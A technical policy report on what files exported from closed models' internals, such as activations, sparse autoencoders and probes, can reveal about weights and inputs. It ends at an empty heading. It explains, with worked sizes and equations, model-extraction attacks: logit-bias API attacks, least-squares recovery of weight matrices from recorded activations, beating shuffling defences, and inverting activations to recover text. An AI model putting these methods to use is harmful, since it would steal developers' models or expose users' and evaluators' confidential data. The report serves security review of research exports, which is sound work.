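# What exported interpretability artifacts reveal about a closed model's weights

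## Closed models, their internals and the files researchers want to take out

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. It produces files such as recordings of the model's internal state, small networks trained on those recordings, and lists of the concepts researchers found. Researchers can share these files with little worry if anyone can already download the model. But if the developer keeps the model's weights private, a file could reveal information about them or help someone copy or attack the model. The risk depends on how the file relates to the computation that produced it.

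### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries, often 100,000 or more. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of d numbers, where d is called the hidden dimension and is several thousand in large models.

The embedding vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it scores the relevance of the earlier ones, mixes information from them in proportion to those scores, and adds the mixture to the token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, passes every entry through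 a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to length d. Writing h for the vector at one token, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the MLP's update is

h ← h + W_out σ(W_in h)

Many of the largest models have a set of alternative MLPs in each layer, called experts, and route each token through only a few of them.

After the last layer, one more matrix, W_U, turns the final vector h into V scores called logits, z = W_U h. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

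The weights are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the vectors the model computes anew for each token as it processes text. An activation at the tenth layer depends on the text so far and on the weights of the embedding and the first ten layers, so a file of activations could disclose something about the weights.

### Closed and open-weight models

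A closed model is one that people can reach only through controlled interfaces, such as a chat product or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. This definition comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and then run, inspect or train further.

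Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that interpretability needs full access to a model's internals, while the APIs of most widely deployed models return text and, at best, log-probabilities for the output tokens. Log-probabilities are far from universally available, and developers calculate them in ways that are neither transparent nor deterministic, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this limited access black-box access and say it is typical of most third-party evaluations today.

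Researchers who can't access a closed model's internals can study an open-weight model as a stand-in, and Chlenski and colleagues ask when such a stand-in can explain a closed model. Open weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* notes that studying how training data shaped a behaviour often also requires the data or checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saved during training.

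### Working where the weights are

A researcher who wants a closed model's activations has to get access to the weights where they are held, because the owner won't release them. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), owners hesitate to give outsiders access because of concerns about user privacy, system security and the value of their intellectual property. Researchers have still done some studies, typically after long legal negotiations, in a secure physical facility, or with tight limits on the questions they could ask.

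One attempt to make this less laborious uses a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment where outsiders run agreed code on weights they cannot read. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. It lets an auditor record and alter activations, trace which experts handle a token, and compute gradients with respect to the input, while separate controls restrict and monitor outgoing data. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave product Pour Demain used, so their enthusiasm needs some discounting. In the trial, interpretability tools ran inside enclaves on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, with a 33 to 38 per cent loss of speed.

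*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses "enclave" to mean an air-gapped network inside a single building. It lists mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computation, among the work that belongs there, along with training and fine-tuning.

Some outside researchers now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and publish findings as the collaboration goes on. Mowshowitz thinks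 the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. An outside team will still be producing interpretability results on closed frontier models, and someone will have to decide what it may take out of the company.

### The artifacts

In this report, an artifact is any file derived from a model's internals, other than the weights, that a researcher may want to export. The sizes below are calculated for a hypothetical small model with 32 layers, d = 4,096 and 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per number. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes. Frontier models are far larger, and most artifacts grow with model size.

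| Artifact | Computed from | Size for the example model | Does using it require running the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | The model's run over chosen texts, recorded at one or more layers | 8 GB per million tokens per layer | No, for analysing them or training other artifacts on them; yes, for recording more |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features | Activations from one layer | About 1 GB for 65,536 features | No, for comparing feature directions; yes, for finding which features a new text activates |
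| Transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input | Recorded inputs and outputs of the layer, usually its MLP | About 1 GB per layer; about 300 GB for a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also write to all later layers | No, for reading how features connect; normally yes, for new text, since something has to supply the layer's input |
| Linear probe, a classifier that reads one property off an activation | Activations, each with a label such as "true" or "false" | 8 KB | Yes, it needs fresh activations |
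| Steering vector, which someone adds to activations to change behaviour; a refusal direction has the same form | Often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of text | 8 KB | Yes, with the ability to alter its activations |
| Feature labels, short texts saying what each feature responds to | The passages that activate a feature most, which another model summarises | A few MB; hundreds of MB with the passages included | No |

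The files vary widely in size. A probe is smaller than most emails, the activations for two million tokens at a single layer take up as much space as the weights, and the cross-layer transcoder is nearly twenty times larger than the model it describes. Size matters in practice because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* caps the bandwidth out of a weight enclave and requires anything above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media.

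Researchers want these files for publication, checking and reuse, and a written summary is a poor substitute for any of the three. If a paper claims that a probe detects deception, a reader with the probe and the activations can refit it, try it on other examples and find out whether it was detecting something simpler, such as sentence length. Without them, the reader has to take the author's word. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, has published terms that could leave readers in this position. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its case. Files also allow reuse. Training a large set of transcoders takes a great deal of computing, and other groups can build on a finished set without repeating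 the work. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, had already identified the underlying difficulty, that closed release makes it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research. Most of those outsiders will never work inside the laboratory, but they could use exported files.

### What developers want to keep private besides the weights

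The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what each side of an external evaluation wants to hide and what it needs from the other. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator requires. A privacy problem arises when the two overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual when the evaluator also holds private information that the owner needs (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). For example, the evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret, while the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds. Watching the evaluator closely enough to be sure would expose the questions.

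The paper lists weights first among the things owners want to protect, because they are expensive and their theft could matter for national security. It then lists six others, including architecture, where design improvements are worth money. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, partly because of architectural innovation. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in some detail but left such details out of its GPT-4 report, citing the competitive landscape. Training methods are sensitive for the same reason, and so are sampling procedures, the ways a system uses extra computation while answering.

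Owners have several reasons to keep training data secret. It is expensive to assemble, especially where it includes human feedback, and it may contain personal or otherwise sensitive material. Bucknall and colleagues add that secrecy helps an owner defend itself against copyright claims. They also say an owner might prefer to be vague about which version of a model an evaluator tested, since that leaves room to show evaluators one model and sell customers another. Owners also have good reason to keep versions without safety training from circulating. They may also want to keep the details of their safeguards secret, since these would help people get round them and would interest competitors.

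Bucknall and colleagues write that owners have an incentive to keep activations private to the extent that someone could use them to extract or reconstruct the model, but they do not measure that extent. They also list model internals among the things evaluators need and call access to them crucial for interpretability-based evaluation, which puts activations in the overlap between P_M and R_E. Logits are in the same overlap, and their risk is better documented. Because z = W_U h, every logit vector lies in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an outsider can use this to work out an undisclosed d.

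Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute and training. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, reports a worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One of its unnamed sources says that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory considers its intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

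### Four harms

"Leaking the model" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them may say nothing about the others.

The most literal is recovering parameters, which means working out the actual numbers in some or all of the model's matrices. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) warns that access to activations and gradients makes this easier, and cites earlier attacks that recovered internal parameters, embedding layers or weights. Recovery can be partial. Someone with one matrix out of several hundred has learned something about the model but cannot generate text with that matrix alone.

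A developer can copy a model's function without having any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs or internal signals, and the result can behave much like the original with quite different weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models through large-scale automated querying. When judging an artifact, it helps to separate distillation from the exfiltration of weights, because a file might speed up imitation without revealing the value of any single weight. Hurel and colleagues group the two as "model theft", which makes sense for a security team that wants to prevent both.

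A deployed model can be attacked without being stolen. In a jailbreak, for example, a user writes inputs that get the model to ignore its safety training. The weights do not change, and the effect ends with the session. The attacker needs ordinary access to the product and some knowledge of its weaknesses, and the worry is that artifacts might supply that knowledge.

Finally, even if the weights stay secure, a file can disclose the model's architecture, its training data, or hazardous knowledge the model absorbed, such as technical detail about dangerous pathogens. In an early enclave demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the evaluators never saw the weights, but the implementation required the owner to show them the architecture.

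Existing risk ratings are too coarse to show how risky it is to export a particular file. After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated read access to model internals as a high risk for model theft and a medium risk for bypassing safeguards, though they call these ratings indicative. This category combines weights, activations and architecture, and the main route to theft they give for it is direct exfiltration of the weights. They don't separately rate a folder of activations or an eight-kilobyte probe.

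## Stored activations: when recorded inputs and outputs determine the weights

Much of a transformer's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices, and anyone who knows enough of a matrix's input vectors and the corresponding outputs can solve for the matrix. A file of activations may contain both, depending on where in the model the researcher recorded them. The last layer is the best place to start because attackers have learned a lot about its weights from its outputs alone.

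### What logits reveal about the last matrix

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked backwards from the model's last step, z = W_U h, to extract parameters from commercial models through their public APIs. Suppose an API returns every logit. An attacker sends n random prompts and writes the answers side by side as the columns of a V × n matrix Q. If H is the d × n matrix of the final vectors, which the attacker cannot see, then

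Q = W_U H

The rank of Q (the number of its columns that are linearly independent) therefore stops growing at d, however many prompts the attacker sends.

Rounding errors make every new vector look slightly independent of the rest, so Carlini and colleagues used a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into separate directions and gives each one a size. The real directions are large and those due to rounding are tiny, so the number of directions before the sharpest drop in size is d. The decomposition also yields the product W_U G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. G remains unknown because a model with W_U G as its last matrix and G⁻¹h as its final vector would produce exactly the same logits. They proved that queries alone can never determine W_U exactly in a transformer with residual connections. In principle an attacker could narrow G to a rotation or reflection, which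 leaves about d²/2 unknown numbers instead of d², but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do this.

They first tried the method on models with known weights. To measure the error, they looked for the G that brought the extracted matrix closest to the real one, then compared the two entry by entry.

| Model | True d | Recovered d | Typical error per entry of W_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
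| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialised matrix would be off by about 0.02. The miss on GPT-2 Small occurs because, at the model's default precision, its final vectors occupy only 757 of the 768 available directions.

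Commercial APIs did not return every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The attackers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. This gave them each token's logit relative to the reference, and they repeated it across the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on five of its models. They found d = 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and extracted both models' full W_U for about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 they recovered only d, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the matrices would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that all the dimensions were correct and asked the attackers not to publish those for GPT-3.5. The attackers later deleted the data.

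OpenAI then stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its API. Carlini and colleagues also describe slower versions that need no log-probabilities and instead adjust the bias until a given token ranks first, so such changes make the attack more expensive but don't prevent it. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer because of the nonlinear steps in between.

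### What the final activations add

A researcher who exports the final vectors supplies the H that these attackers lacked. The hidden dimension no longer takes any work, since it is the length of each vector in the file. The last matrix follows from

W_U = Q H⁺

where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, the matrix that gives the best least-squares solution. G disappears, because the vectors are already in the model's own coordinates. (If the laboratory had secretly rotated them before export, the result would be a correspondingly rotated W_U.) The recipient needs d linearly independent vectors, which a few pages of varied text should supply.

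If the file doesn't include logits, the recipient can send the same texts to the public API and collect log-probabilities, provided the API returns them. At any one position, log-probabilities differ from logits by the same amount for every token, and this offset has no effect on the predictions. Collection is much slower if the API reports only the top few tokens, since rare tokens seldom appear among them.

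In most current models, recordings of the residual stream from before the first layer contain the embedding matrix row for each distinct token in the text, so there are no equations to solve.

### Solving for a matrix inside the model

The same calculation works for any matrix W inside the model if the researcher records its input and output vectors. If the inputs are the columns of X and the corresponding outputs are the columns of Y, then Y = WX, and W = YX⁺ as long as there are as many linearly independent inputs as entries in each input.

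Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a hidden dimension of 4,096. In each MLP, two matrices, called the gate and up projections, each turn the input into a vector of 14,336 numbers. The model combines the two vectors, and a down projection returns the result to length 4,096. The gate projection in one layer has 14,336 × 4,096 entries, or about 58.7 million weights. Solving for it requires 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words of English. Each token contributes 4,096 input numbers and 14,336 output numbers. At two bytes per number, the export is about 151 MB and determines 117 MB of weights.

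The table gives the same calculation for other matrices in the model. It assumes the minimum number of tokens.

| Matrix | Tokens needed | Activations exported | Weights determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention query projection, 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 67 MB | 34 MB |
| MLP gate projection, 14,336 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 151 MB | 117 MB |
| MLP down projection, 4,096 × 14,336 | 14,336 | 528 MB | 117 MB |
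| Last matrix W_U, 128,256 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.08 GB | 1.05 GB |

The activations needed to determine a weight matrix always take up more space than the matrix itself, because the outputs alone contain as many numbers as the matrix has entries. Disguising weights as activations therefore wouldn't help someone smuggle out a smaller file. But interpretability datasets are far bigger than the minimum needed to recover the weights. A million tokens recorded on both sides of the gate projection would take up about 37 GB and contain 244 times as many tokens as the calculation requires. A reviewer might well approve the export of that dataset, even if they would never approve the export of a weight matrix.

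Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of recovery from start to finish in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. Their setting was somewhat different: cryptographic systems that let a customer run a company's private model without either party seeing the other's data. Encrypting the nonlinear steps is slow, so some of these systems send the activations to the customer, who computes those steps unencrypted. The customer then has the inputs and outputs of every matrix. To stop the customer from using them to recover the weights, the designers randomly shuffled the entries of each vector before sending it, with a new order each time.

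Li and colleagues got round the shuffling by sending the same prompt thousands of times. Apart from the shuffling, the resulting vectors differed only by small random rounding errors in the cryptography, so they could line up the entries by matching the closest values. Then they solved for the matrices. The rows and columns came out in an unknown order, which doesn't affect the copy as long as neighbouring layers use the same order.

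They tested the attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for an estimated cost of under a dollar each. Most of the recovered weights differed from the originals by only 0.0001 to 0.01, by their measure. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was at first higher in the copies, rising from 31.8 to 44.5 for Pythia-70m and from 21.1 to 47.9 for GPT-2. After at most six minutes of fine-tuning, it fell to 32.4 and 21.2. Fine-tuned versions of the originals would have been a fairer comparison, since fine-tuning can itself lower perplexity, but the copies were clearly good enough to be useful.

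Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues report that accuracy declines as models grow. Some of the difficulty came from the shuffling. Nearly identical vectors barely span the space, so small errors in them become large errors in the weights. The experiment used 16 times the theoretical minimum number of queries to compensate. Activations from varied, unshuffled text would avoid much of that problem. Weights along directions those activations rarely use would still be poorly determined, although they also matter little for processing similar text.

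### Recordings with something missing

Interpretability researchers often record less than this. In a transcoder's training data, for example, a nonlinear step and more than one matrix usually separate each input from its output. The equations for the weights are then nonlinear, and the pseudoinverse cannot solve them. A shortage of data is unlikely to protect the weights. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million weights, and each token supplies 4,096 equations, so about 43,000 tokens supply as many equations as unknowns.

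The recipient could train a new network to fit the recorded pairs, but a network that behaves like the MLP may have quite different weights. If the file also contains the values inside the MLP, the problem splits into linear problems again. For instance, the recipient can recover the down projection by least squares from the combined vectors that enter it and the MLP's outputs. It is therefore worth checking whether an export contains individual neuron activations as well as the residual stream.

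A recipient who has only the residual stream before and after a complete layer also has to separate out attention's contribution. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses when attention weights can be recovered from inputs and outputs. It starts with a single attention head that produces one number. The head scores an earlier token x_i against the current token x_N by computing x_iᵀMx_N, where M combines two of the head's weight matrices. It then converts the scores into proportions, mixes the tokens in those proportions and multiplies the result by a vector v.

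If the input is one token long, all the attention goes to that token, so the output gives v directly. If the input has two tokens, the split between them depends only on the difference between their scores. The learner can work backwards from the output to that difference, which gives a linear equation in the entries of M. About d² such inputs determine M. In practice M usually has a low rank r, often around 128, in which case a number of inputs proportional to rd is enough.

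The learner in this proof can feed in any vectors. Someone with a file recorded from ordinary text cannot choose the vectors, and neither can an API user, who can send only tokens. But a researcher inside an enclave who is allowed to alter activations, as in Pour Demain's design, could make recordings with chosen vectors, and these deserve more scrutiny than recordings from ordinary text. Files of attention proportions also need scrutiny, because the logarithm of the ratio between two proportions equals the difference between their scores. Together with the layer's inputs, these differences give linear equations in M without any special choice of input, though the way most current models build token positions into the scores makes the equations messier.

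Real models have many heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that inputs and outputs cannot in general determine the weights of a multi-head layer. For example, if several heads have the same M, only the sum of their v vectors affects the output, and that sum can be divided among the heads in infinitely many ways. This ambiguity gives a developer little protection against copying, because a thief who finds any of the equivalent sets of weights has a layer that produces the same outputs.

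Low precision protects the weights less than one might expect. Carlini and colleagues found that compressing LLaMA-7B's weights to 8 or even 4 bits made no meaningful difference to recovering its hidden dimension. In the least-squares case, if the researcher saves activations at the precision the model runs at, the recorded inputs are exactly the numbers the model multiplied, and only the outputs contain rounding errors. These errors tend to average out, so a hundred times as many tokens should reduce the error in the weights by roughly a factor of ten. Saving the activations at lower precision also introduces errors into the inputs, and extra tokens do not completely remove their effect.

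Quantizing the weights themselves may even help the recipient recover them. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values within its group, so a rough estimate is often enough to identify the right one. Recovering attention weights is more sensitive to error. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' proof, the method tolerates less error in each output as the dimension grows, but this bound is only what the proof guarantees, and an actual attack might tolerate more.

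A file from one middle layer contains inputs without outputs, or the reverse, so a reader can't use it alone to solve for a weight matrix. It still reveals d and which directions the model uses most. If the texts are included, the file also records what the embedding matrix and all the layers up to that point compute together, and a developer could use it to train a copy. Another release may also supply the missing half. If one team publishes the inputs to an MLP and another later publishes the same layer's gate outputs on the same public texts, a reader can combine the two files to solve for the gate projection, which neither file reveals alone.

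### Explanations that revealed small models

In 2018, many researchers explained an image classifier's decisions with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. These maps are usually based on the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a small change in each input number. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that a company offering such explanations could unintentionally reveal enough for others to reconstruct its model.

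For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w, so one explanation reveals everything. Milli and colleagues extended this to a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = Σ w_i max(A_i·x, 0)

Taking the maximum with zero is called ReLU. Unit i is on when A_i·x is positive and off when it is negative, and the gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over all the units that are on. As x moves, the gradient changes only when a unit switches, and it changes by that unit's w_i A_i or its negative. Their algorithm moves along a random line and uses binary search to find each change, which gives the unit's weights except for the sign. A set of linear equations then determines the signs.

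This produces a network that computes the same function as the original. If the vectors A_i are linearly independent, it takes on the order of m log m queries, regardless of input size. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dm queries, where d is now the number of input values.

Milli and colleagues had no exact method for larger image classifiers, so they trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients. They needed 10 gradient queries to copy a small convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for the deeper VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered inputs, a common way of making saliency maps clearer, gave practically no protection against copying.

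Counterfactual explanations can also help an attacker. They give the smallest change that would have altered a decision, such as how much more income a rejected applicant would need to get a loan. These examples lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, and *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) used this to train more faithful copies. The paper also showed that, for smooth, convex boundaries, the expected disagreement between the copy and the original shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of queries and d is the number of input variables. At that rate, an attacker with 10 input variables needs about 23 times as many queries to halve the error. With thousands of variables, halving it would take too many queries to be feasible.

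Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why exact extraction methods for ReLU networks did not carry over to commercial language models. These models take tokens, so an attacker cannot make small changes to the input and observe how the output changes. They also use other nonlinearities, attention, normalisation and residual connections, which the methods could not handle. They are orders of magnitude larger than any previously extracted network, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

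Exported activations remove several of these obstacles. The recipient gets internal vectors instead of tokens, often at the model's own precision. If both the inputs and outputs of a matrix are recorded, the calculation doesn't involve the nonlinearities or the rest of the architecture. The model's size also matters less because each matrix is a separate problem, and solving for one with 4,096 inputs is routine on an ordinary computer.

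*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete parameter recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. That is a reasonable summary of what people can do through an API or by probing a device, but a poor guide to the risk from a file that contains the inputs and outputs of individual matrices. Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to the case of such a file, but its models had at most about a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, so the case for worrying about larger models rests mainly on the algebra.

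### Recovering the text from the activations

A file of activations can also reveal the text that produced it. This matters a great deal if the text comes from users' conversations or an evaluator's confidential test questions, but hardly at all if it is a public dataset.

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work showing that different inputs produce different hidden vectors, so the text is recoverable from those vectors in principle. Recovering it from logits is harder. The paper's method searches for an input that reproduces the observed logits. On models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters, it reconstructed natural text of up to 17 tokens without false positives. Text length and vocabulary size affected the difficulty more than model size did.

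Internal activations are more revealing. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) present a method for recovering text from GPT-2's last-layer vectors. The method guesses the missing token's embedding, adjusts it gradually until the model produces something close to the recorded vector, and only then chooses an actual token. They conclude that the vectors are as sensitive as the original text, although GPT-2 is a small, old model.

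Vectors exported from deep in a model can still reveal the meaning of the input text, despite many layers of processing. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested four attacks on such vectors, using material that included medical dialogues and requests for help with code. The attacks could recover text with a similar meaning even after the defender added enough noise to damage the model's output significantly.

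Many of these methods require the weights. Słowikowski and Majewski's method needs them to compute each adjustment by passing gradients back through the model, and Skapars and colleagues' method needs them too. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), which recovers prompts from a model's written answers, also assumes that the attacker has the weights, and notes that companies such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish theirs while running public services. An outsider who receives activations from a closed model cannot use these three methods directly, but *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* includes attacks for people without the weights.

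Another option is to train a decoder, a separate model that learns to turn activations back into text. This requires pairs of texts and activations, which a research export often contains. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies models split across several parties' computers, reports that earlier decoders become much less accurate on long texts. Still, a researcher who publishes most of a dataset in full and removes the text from only the sensitive part has given readers pairs to train a decoder on.

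The developer of a closed model has the weights, so it is much better placed than any outsider to recover inputs from stored activations. If an evaluator keeps its test questions secret but leaves the resulting activations on the developer's systems, the developer can use the most effective methods to try to reconstruct the questions.

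## What a sparse autoencoder dictionary contains, compared with the weights

Recorded activations can determine a weight matrix if they include both its inputs and its outputs. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on recorded activations, usually from a single place in the model, and may then want to export the SAE without the recordings. Training compresses billions of activation vectors into one list of directions and discards nearly everything else, including which text produced each vector. What the directions reveal about the weights depends mostly on the task the SAE was trained to perform.

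### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, a vector of d numbers, and computes M numbers from it, one for each feature:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The features that remain are active, and the decoder uses their values to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's value, sums the results, and adds a fixed vector b_dec. The dictionary usually has far more directions (M) than the activation has dimensions (d), but typically only a few dozen or a few hundred features are active for a given token.

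Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used this one for the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open-weight Gemma 2 models:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Here σ is JumpReLU, which keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that feature. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep the k largest values. Older SAEs use ReLU and penalise the sum of the values.

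Each SAE in the collection was trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues report using more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB, and the whole project saved about 20 PiB. A researcher inside a restricted environment would therefore leave the activations there and ask to export only the SAE.

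### File size and information about the weights

Gemma 2 9B has a hidden dimension of 3,584. An SAE with M features on its residual stream has 2 × 3,584 × M entries in its two matrices, plus biases and thresholds that hardly affect the total. The table gives the totals for three of the widths in the collection. The last column is the number of activation values the SAE was trained on, divided by its number of parameters.

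| Features | SAE parameters | Training tokens | Activation numbers per SAE parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 117 million | 4 billion | 122,000 |
| 131,072 | 940 million | 8 billion | 30,500 |
| 1,048,576 | 7.5 billion | 16 billion | 7,600 |

The widest SAE has about four-fifths as many parameters as Gemma 2, but it describes the activations at only one point in one layer. The researcher chooses the SAE's width, M, and a larger M does not put more of the model into the activations. File sizes alone could therefore mislead a reviewer into thinking that somebody was trying to export most of the model.

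Information theory puts a limit on what any of these files can reveal. Let θ be the model's weights, A the activations and D the finished dictionary. The training program computes D from A and some random numbers that have nothing to do with θ, so

I(θ; D) ≤ I(θ; A)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This rule, the data processing inequality, holds whatever the size of D. It does require that nothing else from the model enters the training. Some researchers also penalise an SAE for making the model's own predictions worse, which means passing gradients back through the later layers. The weights of those layers then influence the dictionary too, and the right-hand side has to include them.

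The bound gives little reassurance because its right-hand side is so large. The weights of Gemma 2 9B take up about 18 GB at two bytes per number, compared with 100 TiB of activations from one site. Together with the text that produced them, that many activations constrain every weight that contributes to them, and in principle might determine the combined effect of those weights almost completely. If the bound were the only protection, a dictionary could reveal everything about the model up to its layer.

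In practice an SAE keeps far less. Even the widest one in the table has only one parameter for every 7,600 numbers it was trained on. Its training also doesn't use the text, so its loss depends on which activation vectors occur and how often, not on which passage produced each one. If a second model produced the same vectors equally often but for different passages, it would need very different weights and would be useless for predicting text, but an SAE trained on it would learn the same dictionary.

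### An SAE learns to return its own input

An SAE's target is its own input, so the calculation that recovers a weight matrix from its inputs X and outputs Y, W = YX⁺, becomes

W = XX⁺

Once X contains d linearly independent vectors, this is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged and is the same for all models. The SAE's task is harder because only a limited number of features can be active at once. It has to find directions that can rebuild a typical activation using only a few of them, and those directions reflect where the activations lie. The loss doesn't depend on how the next layer would transform the activations.

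In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) contrast sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which approximate the map from a component's inputs to its outputs. They also treat finding a model's features and explaining its computation as distinct achievements, each needing its own evidence. In one case they describe, researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations along a chosen direction, but the edit worked through a route the model had not been using. A direction can therefore be useful for controlling a model without showing how the model normally computes its answers.

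Dictionaries exported from both sides of an MLP show roughly which vectors enter and leave it, but not which output belongs to which input. Activations exported from both sides would show that pairing. Researchers can match features in neighbouring layers by comparing their directions, but in the residual stream this mostly finds features that a layer has passed along unchanged, so it reveals little about what the layer computed.

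An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes SAEs trained on GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (June 2024), when GPT-4's later layers received the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE was missing part of what GPT-4 used.

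That figure is now old, and it makes the loss in quality sound larger than it is, because a language model's prediction error falls slowly as training compute grows and a small increase in error therefore corresponds to a large cut in compute. More recently, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with about a billion parameters each. Replacing activations with their average made the models' predictions worse. Using reconstructions from SAEs trained separately for each model instead recovered 96.3 per cent of the lost prediction quality. In both tests the original model still ran all the computation before and after the SAE, so neither test measures what someone could do with the SAE alone.

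### What the file does disclose

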